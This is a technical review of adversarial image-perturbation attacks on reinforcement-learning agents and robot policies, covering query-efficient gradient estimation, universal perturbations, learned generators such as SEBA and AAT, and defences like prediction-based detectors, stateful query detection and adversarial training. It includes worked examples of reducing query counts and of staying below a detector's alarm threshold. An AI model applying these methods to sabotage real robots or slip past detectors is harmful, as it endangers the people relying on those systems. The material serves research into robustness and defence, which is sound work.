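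*BadWAM* (2026) describes an attack on world-action models, robot policies that predict how the scene will develop as well as what to do. The attacker searches for an image perturbation, within an L-infinity budget, that moves the whole action chunk as far as possible from the one the policy would output for the clean image. The attacker needs to query the policy and read its actions, but does not need to know the correct actions or whether the task succeeded. The attack cut one model's task success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%.

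This attack's objective covers the whole chunk, so it does not target a particular step either. The changes were uneven across the chunk, which suggests that some later actions were easier to change than others. A true time bomb would have to change a particular later action while leaving the first ones almost unchanged. With a chunking policy, an attacker could add that condition to the search, and an experimenter could check it by comparing the chunks produced from the clean and altered images of the same state. If the policy uses random numbers to generate actions, both runs would need the same ones.

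The delay can last only as long as the robot keeps following the same chunk of actions. If a robot carries out ten actions a second and takes a new image after every ten, the last action in a chunk comes at most 0.9 seconds after the first. The robot may correct its course at the next clean image, unless it has already dropped the object it was holding.

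## Saving queries and using history to build perturbations

An attacker who can query the victim can measure its gradient without a surrogate, but this takes many queries. The finite-difference attack of Xiao and colleagues uses 56,448 queries to perturb one stack of four Atari images. The attacker can reduce the number of queries by examining fewer pixels or by reusing one perturbation on many images. It can also train a network beforehand to compute perturbations without further queries. In the attack of He and colleagues, such a network receives a record of the attack so far, which they claim makes the next perturbation more effective.

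### Measuring a gradient with queries

For each input number $x_i$, the attacker queries the victim twice, once with the number raised by a small amount $h$ and once with it lowered by $h$. The slope of the loss $J$ is then approximately

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{J(x+h e_i)-J(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere.

The toy Pong policy from the start of this report has the score $z = 3x_1 + x_2$, which is 0.30 at $x = (0.15, -0.15)$. Raising $x_1$ by $h = 0.01$ changes the score to 0.33 and the loss to 0.5417, and lowering it by the same amount changes them to 0.27 and 0.5672. The estimated slope is $-0.0255/0.02 = -1.28$, which matches the exact value. Two more queries give the slope for $x_2$, and the attacker can then run FGSM.

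An attacker could save almost half the queries by comparing each raised input with the unchanged one, which takes 28,225 queries for the Atari stack. The error then shrinks in proportion to $h$ instead of $h^2$, but some error is acceptable because FGSM uses only the sign of each slope.

The attacker also needs a loss it can compute from the victim's output. In their 2022 version, Xiao and colleagues choose the action with the lowest Q-value and perturb the input to make the victim take it. For continuous actions, they attack DDPG agents, which use one network to choose actions and a separate critic to estimate Q-values. A deployed DDPG agent can run without its critic, so an attacker querying it might see only the action and be unable to identify the worst one. If a victim with a few discrete actions reveals only its choice, a small change to one pixel will usually leave that choice the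 same, so the estimated slope will be zero.

### Examining fewer pixels

Xiao and colleagues reduce the number of queries by assuming that the pixels with the largest gradients lie close together. Their adaptive sampling method

1. estimates the gradient for a random selection of pixels;
2. keeps the pixels whose gradient is at least a threshold $\theta$ in absolute size;
3. estimates the gradient for the neighbours of those pixels;
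4. returns to step 2 with the neighbours, for a fixed number of iterations.

The table shows the average number of queries per image in the driving simulator TORCS, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The last column follows from the two queries that each pixel requires.

| Iterations | Queries | Share of pixels examined |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,233 | 9% |
| 20 | 2,042 | 14% |
| 40 | 3,513 | 25% |
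| 100 | 5,926 | 42% |
| Full finite differences | 14,112 | 100% |

The full count of 14,112 queries allows two for each of the 7,056 pixel positions in one image. But the TORCS agent's network has 12 input channels, presumably four colour images with three channels each. Measuring each channel separately at every position would take 169,344 queries. Xiao and colleagues do not explain the lower figure, but they may have changed all the channels of a pixel together.

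In TORCS, adaptive sampling did about as much damage as full finite differences, which is plausible if a few pixels have most of the influence. FGSM does not change a pixel whose estimated gradient is zero, so the attack changes only pixels the attacker has examined. In a linear model, the effect on the loss is proportional to the sum of the absolute gradients of the changed pixels. If 10% of the pixels account for 80% of that sum, changing only those pixels keeps 80% of the effect.

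The paper also proves that adaptive sampling finds large gradients more efficiently than random sampling under a condition on neighbouring pixels. Let $P$ be the share of all pixels above the threshold, and let $p_1$ be the chance that a pixel falls below it when its neighbour is only slightly above it. The condition is

$$p_1 < 1 - P.$$

If 10% of pixels are above the threshold, $p_1$ must be below 0.9, which means that the neighbour of a pixel with a large gradient must be more likely than a random pixel to have a large gradient. The proof shows that the method works if large gradients cluster, but it doesn't show that they cluster in an agent's inputs. The paper's illustration of clustering comes from an image classifier.

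Even the setting with the fewest queries in the table would need about 18,500 queries a second to attack an agent that makes 15 decisions a second. Xiao and colleagues mark the method as too slow for real-time use.

### One perturbation for many images

An attacker can spread the cost of a perturbation over many steps by using it repeatedly. In the online sequential attack, Xiao and colleagues estimate the gradient for each of the first $k$ images of an episode and average the results. With FGSM, this gives

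$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x J(x_i)\Big),$$

which the attacker adds to every later image. A perturbation that works on many inputs is called universal.

Full finite differences take 141,120 queries for ten images and 846,720 for 60. If the attacker uses only the 20% of images with the most varied Q-values, the 60 images are reduced to 12, which take 169,344 queries. Ten iterations of adaptive sampling on those 12 images would take about 14,800. The attacker needs no more queries after that, whereas computing a new perturbation for each of the next 440 images with full finite differences would take 6.2 million.

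Patterns made in this way from estimated gradients removed over 95% of the TORCS agent's reward. Those made from 60 images left more reward than those made from ten, but they were not necessarily worse, because the agent drove undisturbed for 50 more frames and kept the reward it earned in that time.

The best $k$ varied by game. Ten images were enough for a strong attack in Pong. In Enduro, a simpler driving game, 160 images worked better than 10 or 60. Xiao and colleagues conclude that each environment has at least one $k$ that gives reasonably good results, but a real attacker would have to choose $k$ without seeing those results.

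They also classify the attack as fast enough for real time. Adding the finished pattern is that fast, but computing it may not be. If an agent makes 15 decisions a second, 60 images arrive in four seconds, and the attacker would have to make 846,720 queries by then to start on time. The attacker could instead store the images and start later, or prepare the pattern in an earlier episode if the same pattern works in the next one.

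Korkmaz's finding that sensitive directions are strongly correlated across states of a game partly explains why a fixed pattern works in so many situations. The toy policy suggests another reason. The perturbation $(-0.1, -0.1)$ always lowers the score by 0.4, so it constantly pushes the agent towards moving down. This is harmful only when the agent should move up. A constant push to one side could take a car off the road, but it would do less damage in a task where the agent has time to recover.

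The real-time attacks of Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, mentioned earlier for the damage they did to Atari agents, also use universal perturbations.

### How SEBA trains a perturbation generator

A fixed pattern cannot adapt to what is happening in the game. Xiao and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to compute a new perturbation for each image in a single pass. In TORCS, the network's perturbations did more damage than FGSM, but training it required the victim's gradients. SEBA, by Huang, Jin and colleagues, trains such a network using only the victim's actions and the rewards from the environment. It consists of four neural networks.

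- The generator receives the current image and outputs a perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel, or about 0.031.
- The shadow critic receives a perturbed image and the victim's action, and estimates the discounted return that will follow.
- The discriminator tries to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones.
- The world model predicts the next image and reward from past images and actions.

The attacker first trains the world model on recorded steps from the real environment. Training then alternates between the critic and the generator for 20 rounds, with 5,000 steps for each.

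To train the critic, the attacker keeps the generator fixed and lets the victim act on perturbed images. If $\hat{x}_t$ is the perturbed image and $Q$ the critic, the training target is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{x}_{t+1})}\big[Q(\hat{x}_{t+1},a)\big].$$

The next action comes from the victim's response to another perturbed image, so the critic estimates the return assuming the attack continues. After each real step, the world model generates four imagined steps for further training.

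To train the generator, the attacker keeps the critic fixed and minimises

$$-\log D(\hat{x}) + \lambda\, Q(\hat{x},a), \qquad \lambda = 1,$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image is clean. The generator thus learns perturbations that look natural and lead to a low return. (A later formula in the paper gives the critic's term the opposite sign, which would raise the return and is presumably a mistake.)

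A perturbation harms the victim by changing its action, but the attacker cannot compute how the action depends on the image. The generator therefore follows the critic's gradient with the action held fixed. That gradient is useful only if the critic has learned which features of a perturbed image tend to precede a low return. When the team trained the critic on clean images instead, the attack became weaker in all five robot tasks, which supports this explanation. In Walker Walk, for example, the victim's return rose from 35.7 to 118.1.

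### SEBA's results and query costs

Huang, Jin and colleagues tested SEBA on robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots see their surroundings through images, and their policies were trained with a version of SAC adapted to images. All attacks had the same budget of 8/255, and the table shows mean returns over ten random seeds. PGD and maximal action difference use the victim's gradients, while the others do not. SimBA and Square attack image classifiers by trying out changes and keeping those that work. Zhang and colleagues introduced the learned attack on return in 2021.

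| Task | No attack | PGD | Maximal action difference | SimBA | Square | Learned attack on return | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859.3 | 150.7 | 29.0 | 52.2 | 182.9 | 271.7 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944.3 | 342.8 | 149.6 | 68.8 | 752.2 | 631.3 | 35.7 |
| Walker Run | 718.2 | 118.4 | 38.6 | 32.9 | 258.4 | 325.9 | 17.1 |
| Reacher Hard | 870.9 | 232.3 | 26.2 | 2.7 | 870.7 | 592.6 | 0.3 |
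| Hopper Stand | 849.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 652.1 | 331.9 | 1.3 |

SEBA had the lowest mean in every task, though in Hopper Stand it was nearly tied with maximal action difference and PGD. The learned attack on return did much worse on these image-based tasks than on robots that receive a short list of numbers. Huang, Jin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the image. The learned attack has to find values for about 21,000 numbers at each step by trial and error, whereas SEBA's critic provides a gradient for all of them.

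The comparison does not include random noise, but the Square results suggest that noise would not be enough to change the return much in Reacher Hard. Square tries random changes within the same budget, and it left the return in that task almost unchanged.

On three Atari games, SEBA was less effective than PA-AD, a white-box method that uses reinforcement learning to choose which direction to push the victim's policy. The paper's results table lists Rainbow as the victim's algorithm, although the introduction to the experiments mentions PPO.

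| Game | No attack | PA-AD (white-box) | Learned attack on return | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 18 | 3 |
| Alien | 8,858 | 443 | 7,400 | 982 |

Under SEBA's attack, the Pong agent still won by three points on average, whereas PA-AD made it lose every point.

In the robot tasks, SEBA needs 160,000 real steps and 800,000 victim queries for training, and no queries during the attack. SimBA needs no training but makes 400 queries at every step, so it reaches 800,000 queries after 2,000 steps. SEBA therefore uses fewer queries in attacks longer than that. The learned attack on return took 4 million real steps and 4 million queries to train.

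The world model reduces the number of real environment steps but not the number of victim queries, because the victim must respond to the imagined images too. Without the world model, SEBA needed 800,000 real steps and still 800,000 queries, and its attacks were about as strong. The world model is therefore useful to an attacker who has difficulty running the environment for many steps, but not to one whose main problem is a limit on queries.

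Removing the discriminator also had little effect on the returns, but it increased the Fréchet Inception Distance from 62 to 97. This distance measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ.

Huang, Jin and colleagues also adapted SEBA to control part of the victim's action. They chose one joint of each robot and tried to keep its command, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, within a range of width 0.2. SEBA achieved this in 91 to 99% of attempts, compared with 37 to 77% for PGD. The researchers do not report how often the command falls within the chosen range without an attack. If commands were spread evenly, 10% would fall within it, but a robot with a regular gait may produce some values more often than others.

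### AAT's memory of past steps

SEBA's generator receives only the current observation. He et al. argue that the damage from such attacks is limited because their perturbations have too little connection to earlier ones. Their method, AAT, therefore uses recent observations, the victim's actions and its own previous perturbations.

AAT processes this history with self-attention, a technique in which a network decides how much weight to give each earlier step. The network turns the features of every step into three vectors called a query, a key and a value. (This query is internal to the network and does not involve the victim.) It then compares queries with keys to calculate the weights, and uses these to average the values:

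$$O = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}+M\Big)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value vectors, $d$ is their length, and $M$ prevents each step from using information from later steps.

AAT does this separately for the last 5, 10 and 20 steps. If $o^{(j)}$ is the result for window $j$ and $h_t$ describes the current step, it combines the three results as

$$z_t = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \sigma\big(W[o^{(j)};h_t]\big)\odot o^{(j)}.$$

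The sigmoid $\sigma$ produces a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, and $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its weight. The network can therefore rely on the short window in some situations and the long window in others. He and colleagues intend the short window to help change the immediate decision and the long window to keep the attack consistent over time.

### Learning from recorded attacks

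AAT learns from recordings of other attacks. In the black-box tests, He and colleagues collected 40,000 episodes by attacking substitute policies with FGSM, random noise and three other methods, including Lin and colleagues' strategically-timed attack. AAT learns to produce small perturbations that make the substitute take the recorded actions.

Simply imitating these recordings would reproduce the bad attacks along with the good ones. AAT therefore estimates each perturbation's advantage $A$, which is how much better it serves the attacker than a reference value for the same situation. The reference value is close to the best result in the recordings. Estimates for unfamiliar situations can be far too high, so AAT reduces large ones using

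$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, an advantage of 10 becomes 0.91, and no result can exceed 1. During the attack, a separate network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and AAT generates a perturbation to match it.

The paper includes a theorem that this weighting improves a lower bound on performance. But the theorem assumes that the weighted estimates are at least as accurate as the original ones, and that the gain in accuracy outweighs the advantage the weighting removes. It does not show when either assumption holds. The experiments are more useful evidence. In Breakout, replacing the ordinary advantage with the weighted one lowered the range of the black-box victims' scores from 25.7–36.8 to 20.2–28.3.

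The weighting cannot make up for recordings of ineffective attacks. In Seaquest, AAT lowered a DQN agent's score from 2,385 to 360 after training on episodes in which FGSM had removed more than 80% of the reward. When it trained on episodes with random perturbations, it lowered the score only to 2,326.

### How AAT compares with other attacks

He and colleagues state that AAT outperforms existing reward-based attacks, such as PA-AD, by about 3%. Reward-based attacks are trained to find perturbations that lower the victim's return. The table compares AAT with the best of four such attacks for each victim in the black-box tests. Every attack used substitute policies, and the scores are averages over ten runs.

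| Game | Victim | No attack | Best reward-based baseline | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | DQN | 355.8 | 40.6 | 28.3 |
| Breakout | A3C | 384.5 | 45.3 | 20.4 |
| Breakout | TRPO | 412.6 | 46.7 | 22.2 |
| Breakout | PPO | 426.6 | 48.2 | 20.2 |
| Pong | DQN | 19.8 | −13.6 | −18.3 |
| Pong | A3C | 21.0 | −11.4 | −18.5 |
| Pong | TRPO | 20.6 | −16.4 | −16.1 |
| Pong | PPO | 21.0 | −15.7 | −19.0 |
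| Chopper Command | DQN | 3,556 | 894 | 569 |
| Chopper Command | A3C | 3,864 | 1,894 | 629 |
| Chopper Command | TRPO | 3,615 | 1,353 | 610 |
| Chopper Command | PPO | 3,843 | 988 | 636 |

AAT did best in 11 of the 12 cases. The paper doesn't say how the 3% figure was calculated. In Breakout, AAT removed 3 to 7 percentage points more of the victim's original score than the best baseline. In Chopper Command, the difference was 9 to 33 percentage points.

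The paper also reports black-box results for Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders, but these are unreliable. In Qbert, every attack has the same average score in the black-box and white-box tests, to two decimal places. Separate experiments would not produce such a match, so the figures were probably copied by mistake. The score for AAT's black-box attack on the DQN agent in Qbert also differs between tables, from 50.56 in the main results to 598.55 in another table.

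In a football simulator, He and colleagues noticed that gradient-based attacks such as FGSM often made the player with the ball lose control of it. AAT tended to make the player pass to an opponent instead, which gave the other team more chances to score.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of history. AAT also differs from the baselines in its network, its training data and its use of advantages, and any of these could explain its better results.

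### When the current state is enough

In theory, an attacker may not need history. Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees the full state and faces a fixed victim without memory has an optimal attack that depends only on the current state.

He and colleagues criticise PA-AD for generating perturbations independently of earlier ones, but such an attack is not necessarily short-sighted. An attacker needs to consider how a perturbation will affect later rewards, and it can do so without remembering how the game reached its present state. Similarly, a chess player who knows the position and the rules about castling and repetition can find the best move without the rest of the game record. Planning ahead and remembering the past are separate abilities, but AAT's experiments change both at once.

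The theorem's assumptions often fail in practice, however. How much history the attacker then needs depends on which assumption fails.

**Partial observation.** Like the victim, the attacker needs more than one Pong image to know which way the ball is moving. In general, the attacker can summarise the past as a belief, meaning a probability $b_t(s)$ for each possible state. After the victim takes action $a_t$ and a new observation $o_{t+1}$ arrives, the belief becomes

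$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s),$$

where $O$ is the probability of the observation in state $s'$. An attacker who can calculate this needs only the latest belief and can discard the recordings. A black-box attacker usually lacks the probabilities $p$ and $O$, so a network that reads the recent history is a practical substitute.

If the victim's input is a stack of the last four images, the attacker can already have altered three of them. Suppose the victim moves up while its score is above 0, its clean score is 0.30, and each altered image in the stack lowers the score by 0.08. The attacker then has to alter four images in a row to change the action. If it can make only a limited number of attacks, it must start three steps before the step where it wants the action to change, and remember that it has started. But it never needs to remember more than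 three earlier perturbations. If the victim has a recurrent layer, its internal values can depend on everything it has seen in the episode, so an attacker who cannot read those values may benefit from a much longer history.

Suppose an attacker has a limited number of attacks for the whole episode. Changing the victim's action now would reduce its reward by 1 point, and there is a 50% chance of a later opportunity to reduce it by 3. An attacker with one attack left should wait, since waiting reduces the reward by 1.5 points on average, but an attacker with two left should use one now. The attacker needs no record of the past beyond a count of the attacks remaining.

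**A detector with memory.** Suppose a detector keeps a running total $c$ of suspicious changes, reducing it by 10% at each step before adding the size of the new perturbation. If every perturbation has size 1, the total after $n$ steps is $10(1-0.9^n)$. If the alarm threshold is 5, the attacker can perturb at most six steps in a row without triggering the alarm. An attacker that knows the detector's rule again needs to track a single number, the current total. If the detector compares successive images, the attacker also has to remember its last perturbation.

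A black-box attacker can learn about the victim during the attack. Suppose the victim is equally likely to be one of two agents, each vulnerable to a different perturbation. An attacker with no memory can expect five successes in ten attempts. An attacker that remembers whether its first perturbation worked has a 50% chance of success on the first attempt and then succeeds every time, averaging 9.5 successes. To learn this way, the attacker must tell whether the victim's action changed, which requires a good prediction of what the victim would have done without the perturbation.

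This last case is the best argument for using a long history in black-box attacks. AAT receives its own past perturbations and the victim's responses, so it could in principle adapt in this way. A rise in its success rate during an episode would suggest that it does, but He and colleagues do not report whether this happens.

When training data is limited, history can also help or hurt in ways that the theory does not cover. A network may recognise a situation more easily from several steps than from one. It may also learn to rely on patterns that hold in the recordings but not in the attack, like the imitators that copied the previous action.

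### What AAT's ablations show

He and colleagues varied the length and structure of AAT's history but did not report a version without history. In one test they used one to five windows, starting with a single window of five steps and doubling the length each time. Performance improved up to three windows but very little after that.

They also compared the three windows with ordinary self-attention on simulated robots. The three windows did more damage in all ten white-box comparisons and eight of the ten black-box ones. Both versions use history, so these results are evidence about how to process it, not whether it is needed.

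The most informative test varied the window lengths in an attack on a Hopper robot. A lower reward means a stronger attack.

| Window lengths | Longest window | Victim's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 583.1 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 8 | 629.8 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 15 | 235.6 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 16 | 209.3 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 20 | 118.3 |
| 8, 16, 32 | 32 | 108.7 |

The attack became much stronger when the longest window grew from 8 steps to 20, and only slightly stronger at 32. The length of the longest window predicts the results almost perfectly, although He and colleagues emphasise the benefit of using windows with different lengths. The results are good evidence that AAT uses a longer history, at least on this robot. However, the result for the default windows matches the paper's white-box score for Hopper (118.6) better than its black-box score (138.3), so the test was probably white-box and therefore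 does not show that history helps a black-box attacker.

It is also unclear why 20 steps should be so much better than eight. The victim stacks four images, so the attacker needs at most three earlier perturbations to know what the victim has stored. Four images should also be enough to estimate how fast the robot is moving. The attack has no episode-wide limit, so the attacker has no need to keep count.

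The training data may explain this. The recordings mix five attack methods that behave differently, some of which leave many steps unperturbed. A short extract may not show which method produced an episode, while 20 steps often would. AAT could then use the longer history to continue the pattern of an effective method. If so, history would help AAT learn from mixed recordings without giving it new information about the victim. He and colleagues also trained AAT on recordings from one method at a time, but they do not report how the window length affected those versions.

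The closest comparison to a control without history is with BCQ, an algorithm that learns from recordings and chooses each action from the current state alone. He and colleagues trained both methods on 10,000 recorded episodes from Seaquest and Qbert, and AAT did more damage. They attribute BCQ's weaker results to its imitating the perturbations in the recordings, which would mean the gap comes from how the methods learn rather than from AAT's use of history.

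A direct test would be to train the same AAT network on the same recordings, first with only the current stack of images and then with histories of 3 and 20 steps. During an attack, the experimenter could also replace the history with one from another episode. If the damage stayed the same, AAT would not be using the history to respond to the victim. Repeating the test on a victim with a recurrent layer would show whether a long history helps more when the victim also has a long memory.

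## Detecting and resisting attacks that unfold over time

A defender can also use sequence information, and usually has better access to it than an outside attacker. The agent's developer can record as many games as needed, knows every action the policy chose, and can train a network to predict what the agent should see next. An image that doesn't match the prediction may have been altered before it reached the agent.

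### Comparing the received image with a predicted one

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a detector on this idea. Three of the four authors had also worked on the strategically-timed attack. At each step $t$, their defender

1. predicts the current image from the previous $m$ images and actions;
2. runs the policy once on the received image $o_t$ and once on the predicted image $\tilde o_t$;
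3. adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities,

$$D_t = \sum_a \big|\pi(a\mid o_t) - \pi(a\mid \tilde o_t)\big|;$$

4. raises an alarm if $D_t$ exceeds a threshold, and then uses the action probabilities from the predicted image.

Suppose the agent assigns "up", "down" and "stay" probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the received Pong image, and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the predicted image. Then $D_t = 0.7 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.4$, out of a possible 2.

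Comparing the images pixel by pixel would be much less useful. The attacks in the experiments had an L-infinity budget of 0.003, which is smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps if pixels range from 0 to 1. Ordinary prediction errors could easily be larger. Comparing actions ignores any error that makes no difference to the policy.

The team trained the prediction network for each game on a million frames of the agent's own play, with 30% of the actions chosen at random, so the network also learned what happens after moves a good player would rarely make. An attacker's recordings of normal play contain few such moves.

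The victims were DQN agents in Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. The attackers used FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, and the optimisation method from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They knew the agents' parameters but did not know about the detector. In the detection tests, they attacked each step with probability one half.

Lin, Liu and colleagues report that their method compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images. They plot precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of successful attacks that raise an alarm) but give no rates in the text. Their agents kept performing well when attackers altered a large share of the images, whereas agents that responded to alarms with random actions did not.

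Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be lower against an attacker who chooses a few steps carefully. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If half the images are altered, 99% of its alarms are correct, but that falls to 15% if the attacker alters only two images in a thousand. In the second case, about ten false alarms in every thousand steps make the agent act on a prediction that disagrees with a genuine image.

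A perturbation with a delayed effect could also get past the check. If it barely changes the action probabilities at the current step, it raises no alarm, and the agent stores the altered image. If the defender predicts only the newest image in the stack, the altered image is in both of the inputs being compared at the next three decisions, so the comparison may not reveal its influence.

The detector depends on accurate predictions. In Pong, the team tested networks saved at different stages of training, and those that predicted more accurately detected attacks better. They consider the method suitable for games and controlled robot settings, but not yet for unconstrained environments, where the next image is much harder to predict.

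They leave open the problem of attackers who know about the detector. Such an attacker cannot rewrite images the agent has already stored, so to mislead the prediction network it would have to start $m$ steps early, which gives the defender more chances to notice. They also argue that no known prediction network could be made to output an adversarial image for a different network. They based this on the methods of 2017 and did not test it with an attack.

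Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Illusory Attacks* that all such checks have a limit. If altered observations follow the same statistical distribution as genuine ones, no test can distinguish them better than guessing. Better prediction doesn't remove this limit, so the defender would need information that the attacker cannot alter, for instance from a second sensor or an authenticated connection.

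### Detecting a series of similar queries

An attacker who estimates a gradient by querying the victim has to submit many nearly identical inputs. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) use a stateful detector, one that remembers earlier queries, to spot this pattern while an attack is being prepared.

The detector keeps a record of each user's queries. A neural network first converts every image into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar lists. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and calculates their average distance from it. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the service can close the user's account and clear the record. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would cause an alarm if they arrived in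 random order.

They tested the detector on an image classifier that returns only its predicted label. An attack that estimates gradients needed 325,200 queries on average and caused 6,377 alarms, while one that follows the boundary between two labels needed 14,720 queries and caused 288. Both attacks eventually succeeded, but an attacker would have needed a new account after every alarm.

These counts are about as high as they could be. After each alarm the record is empty, so the detector needs 50 more queries before it can check another. That allows at most one alarm per 51 queries, or 6,376 and 288 alarms for the two averages.

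Chen and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by disguising the queries, for example by shifting, rotating or brightening the images. With the gradient-estimating attack, every disguise still caused at least a hundred alarms on average. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) later reported that a new kind of adaptive attack was highly effective against four stateful defences, including Chen and colleagues' original detector.

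*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a newer detector and reports that it withstands that adaptive attack unless the attacker adds a substantial amount of noise. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need similarly large perturbations, but this argument is weaker evidence than tests by other teams. Setting a stricter threshold also involves a trade-off. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on detection rates and relate them to the false-alarm rate.

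False alarms would be a particular problem for agents. Photographs sent to a classification service usually differ from one another, but an agent that makes 15 decisions a second receives a long series of nearly identical images during normal play. A similarity threshold suited to photographs could flag all of them. A defender would have to look for similarities that ordinary motion does not explain, such as thousands of copies of one image that each differ by a single pixel.

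Limiting the query rate might be simpler. If a policy server accepts only the 15 images a second that one robot needs, the 56,448 queries for a single finite-difference perturbation would take just over an hour, and SEBA's 800,000 training queries would take almost 15 hours. Neither a limit nor a detector on the server helps if the attacker can query a copy of the victim elsewhere.

Query detection also cannot catch a passive observer such as Zhao and colleagues' attacker, who prepares the attack without submitting any queries. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method and recommend combining it with a defence against transferred perturbations.

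### Training with a learned attacker

A defender facing a passive observer has to make the policy itself harder to mislead. Zhang and colleagues do this through alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). They train the agent against a fixed attacker, then train the attacker against the fixed agent, and repeat. The attacker learns the same way as in their learned attack on return, so the agent faces an opponent that is repeatedly retrained to exploit its current weaknesses.

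Researchers combined ATLA with two kinds of policy. One uses only the current observation, while the other has an LSTM layer, which lets it use earlier observations to interpret the current one. They also tried a smoothness penalty, which discourages the policy from changing its output much when the observation changes slightly.

The table gives the lowest average reward under six attacks: random noise, maximal action difference, the black-box snooping attack, two attacks based on value estimates, and the learned attack on return. For each method, the team trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

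| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO with LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| Training on weaker, gradient-based perturbations | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
| Smoothness penalty alone | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

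Memory did little without adversarial training, and made the result on HalfCheetah slightly worse. A plausible explanation is that training only on genuine observations doesn't reward an agent for checking one against another. Combining memory with ATLA improved the result on all four robots, although the gain of 315 on HalfCheetah is small compared with standard deviations of about 1,500 and 2,100 between episodes.

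Schott and colleagues write that recurrent policies limit the effect of a perturbation in a single image, because they base each decision on a whole sequence. The experiments above do not test this directly, since the attacks perturb every step.

Training on the wrong attack can be worse than no defence: agents trained on weaker perturbations did worse than ordinary PPO agents on Hopper and Walker2d. The full combination was the most robust on every robot and lost relatively little reward when there was no attack. Compared with PPO, its reward was 14% lower on Walker2d, 13% lower on HalfCheetah, 6% lower on Ant and slightly higher on Hopper. The smoothness penalty alone nearly halved HalfCheetah's reward without an attack, from 7,117 to 3,632.

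The snooping attack is the closest of the six to an attack from recordings. Zhang and colleagues report its results separately for ordinary PPO agents and for agents trained with only the smoothness penalty.

| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, snooping attack | Smoothness penalty, no attack | Smoothness penalty, snooping attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,234 | 3,705 | 2,509 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,786 | 4,487 | 3,928 |
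| Ant | 5,687 | 3,668 | 4,292 | 4,079 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,637 | 3,632 | 3,616 |

The penalty reduced the share of reward lost from 36% to 5% on Ant and from 77% to almost nothing on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the defended agent still lost about a third of its reward, about the same as the undefended one. Random noise of the same L-infinity size lowered the defended Hopper agent's reward to 2,710, so the surrogate gave the attacker only a small advantage over noise there.

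An agent can be much less robust to an attacker it did not train against. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) compares ATLA with a version that trains against PA-AD, the stronger attack that also outperformed SEBA on Atari games. Each version did better against the attacker it trained against, but the PA-AD version had by far the larger advantage, so its agents were generally more robust. The ATLA rewards in the table are therefore only the lowest under six particular attacks, and a better attack may reduce them further.

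### Perturbations that change gradually

The attacks used in this training can reverse a perturbation completely from one step to the next. Real disturbances are often more persistent, since a wind from the south-east usually doesn't turn north-west a moment later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore study attackers with two limits:

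$$\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\| \le \bar\varepsilon.$$

A perturbation is temporally coupled if it stays within the usual perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and changes by no more than $\bar\varepsilon$ between steps. In most experiments $\bar\varepsilon = \varepsilon/5$, so an attacker who is pushing one input number up by the full budget needs ten steps to push it down by the same amount. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, the second limit has no effect.

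The extra limit cannot make the best possible attack stronger, because an attacker without it could use the same perturbations. Yet Liang and colleagues found that coupled attacks often did more damage to agents with existing defences. Against one such agent, the attack was strong with $\bar\varepsilon = 0.02$ and weakened as they relaxed the limit. They suggest that the limit helps the attacker learn by leaving fewer possibilities to search, and that constant pressure in one direction makes it harder for a robot to keep its balance. The unrestricted attackers evidently failed to find the best attack, so tests with them made those agents look more robust than they were.

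Their own defence, GRAD, keeps a collection of agents and a collection of attackers. In each round, it

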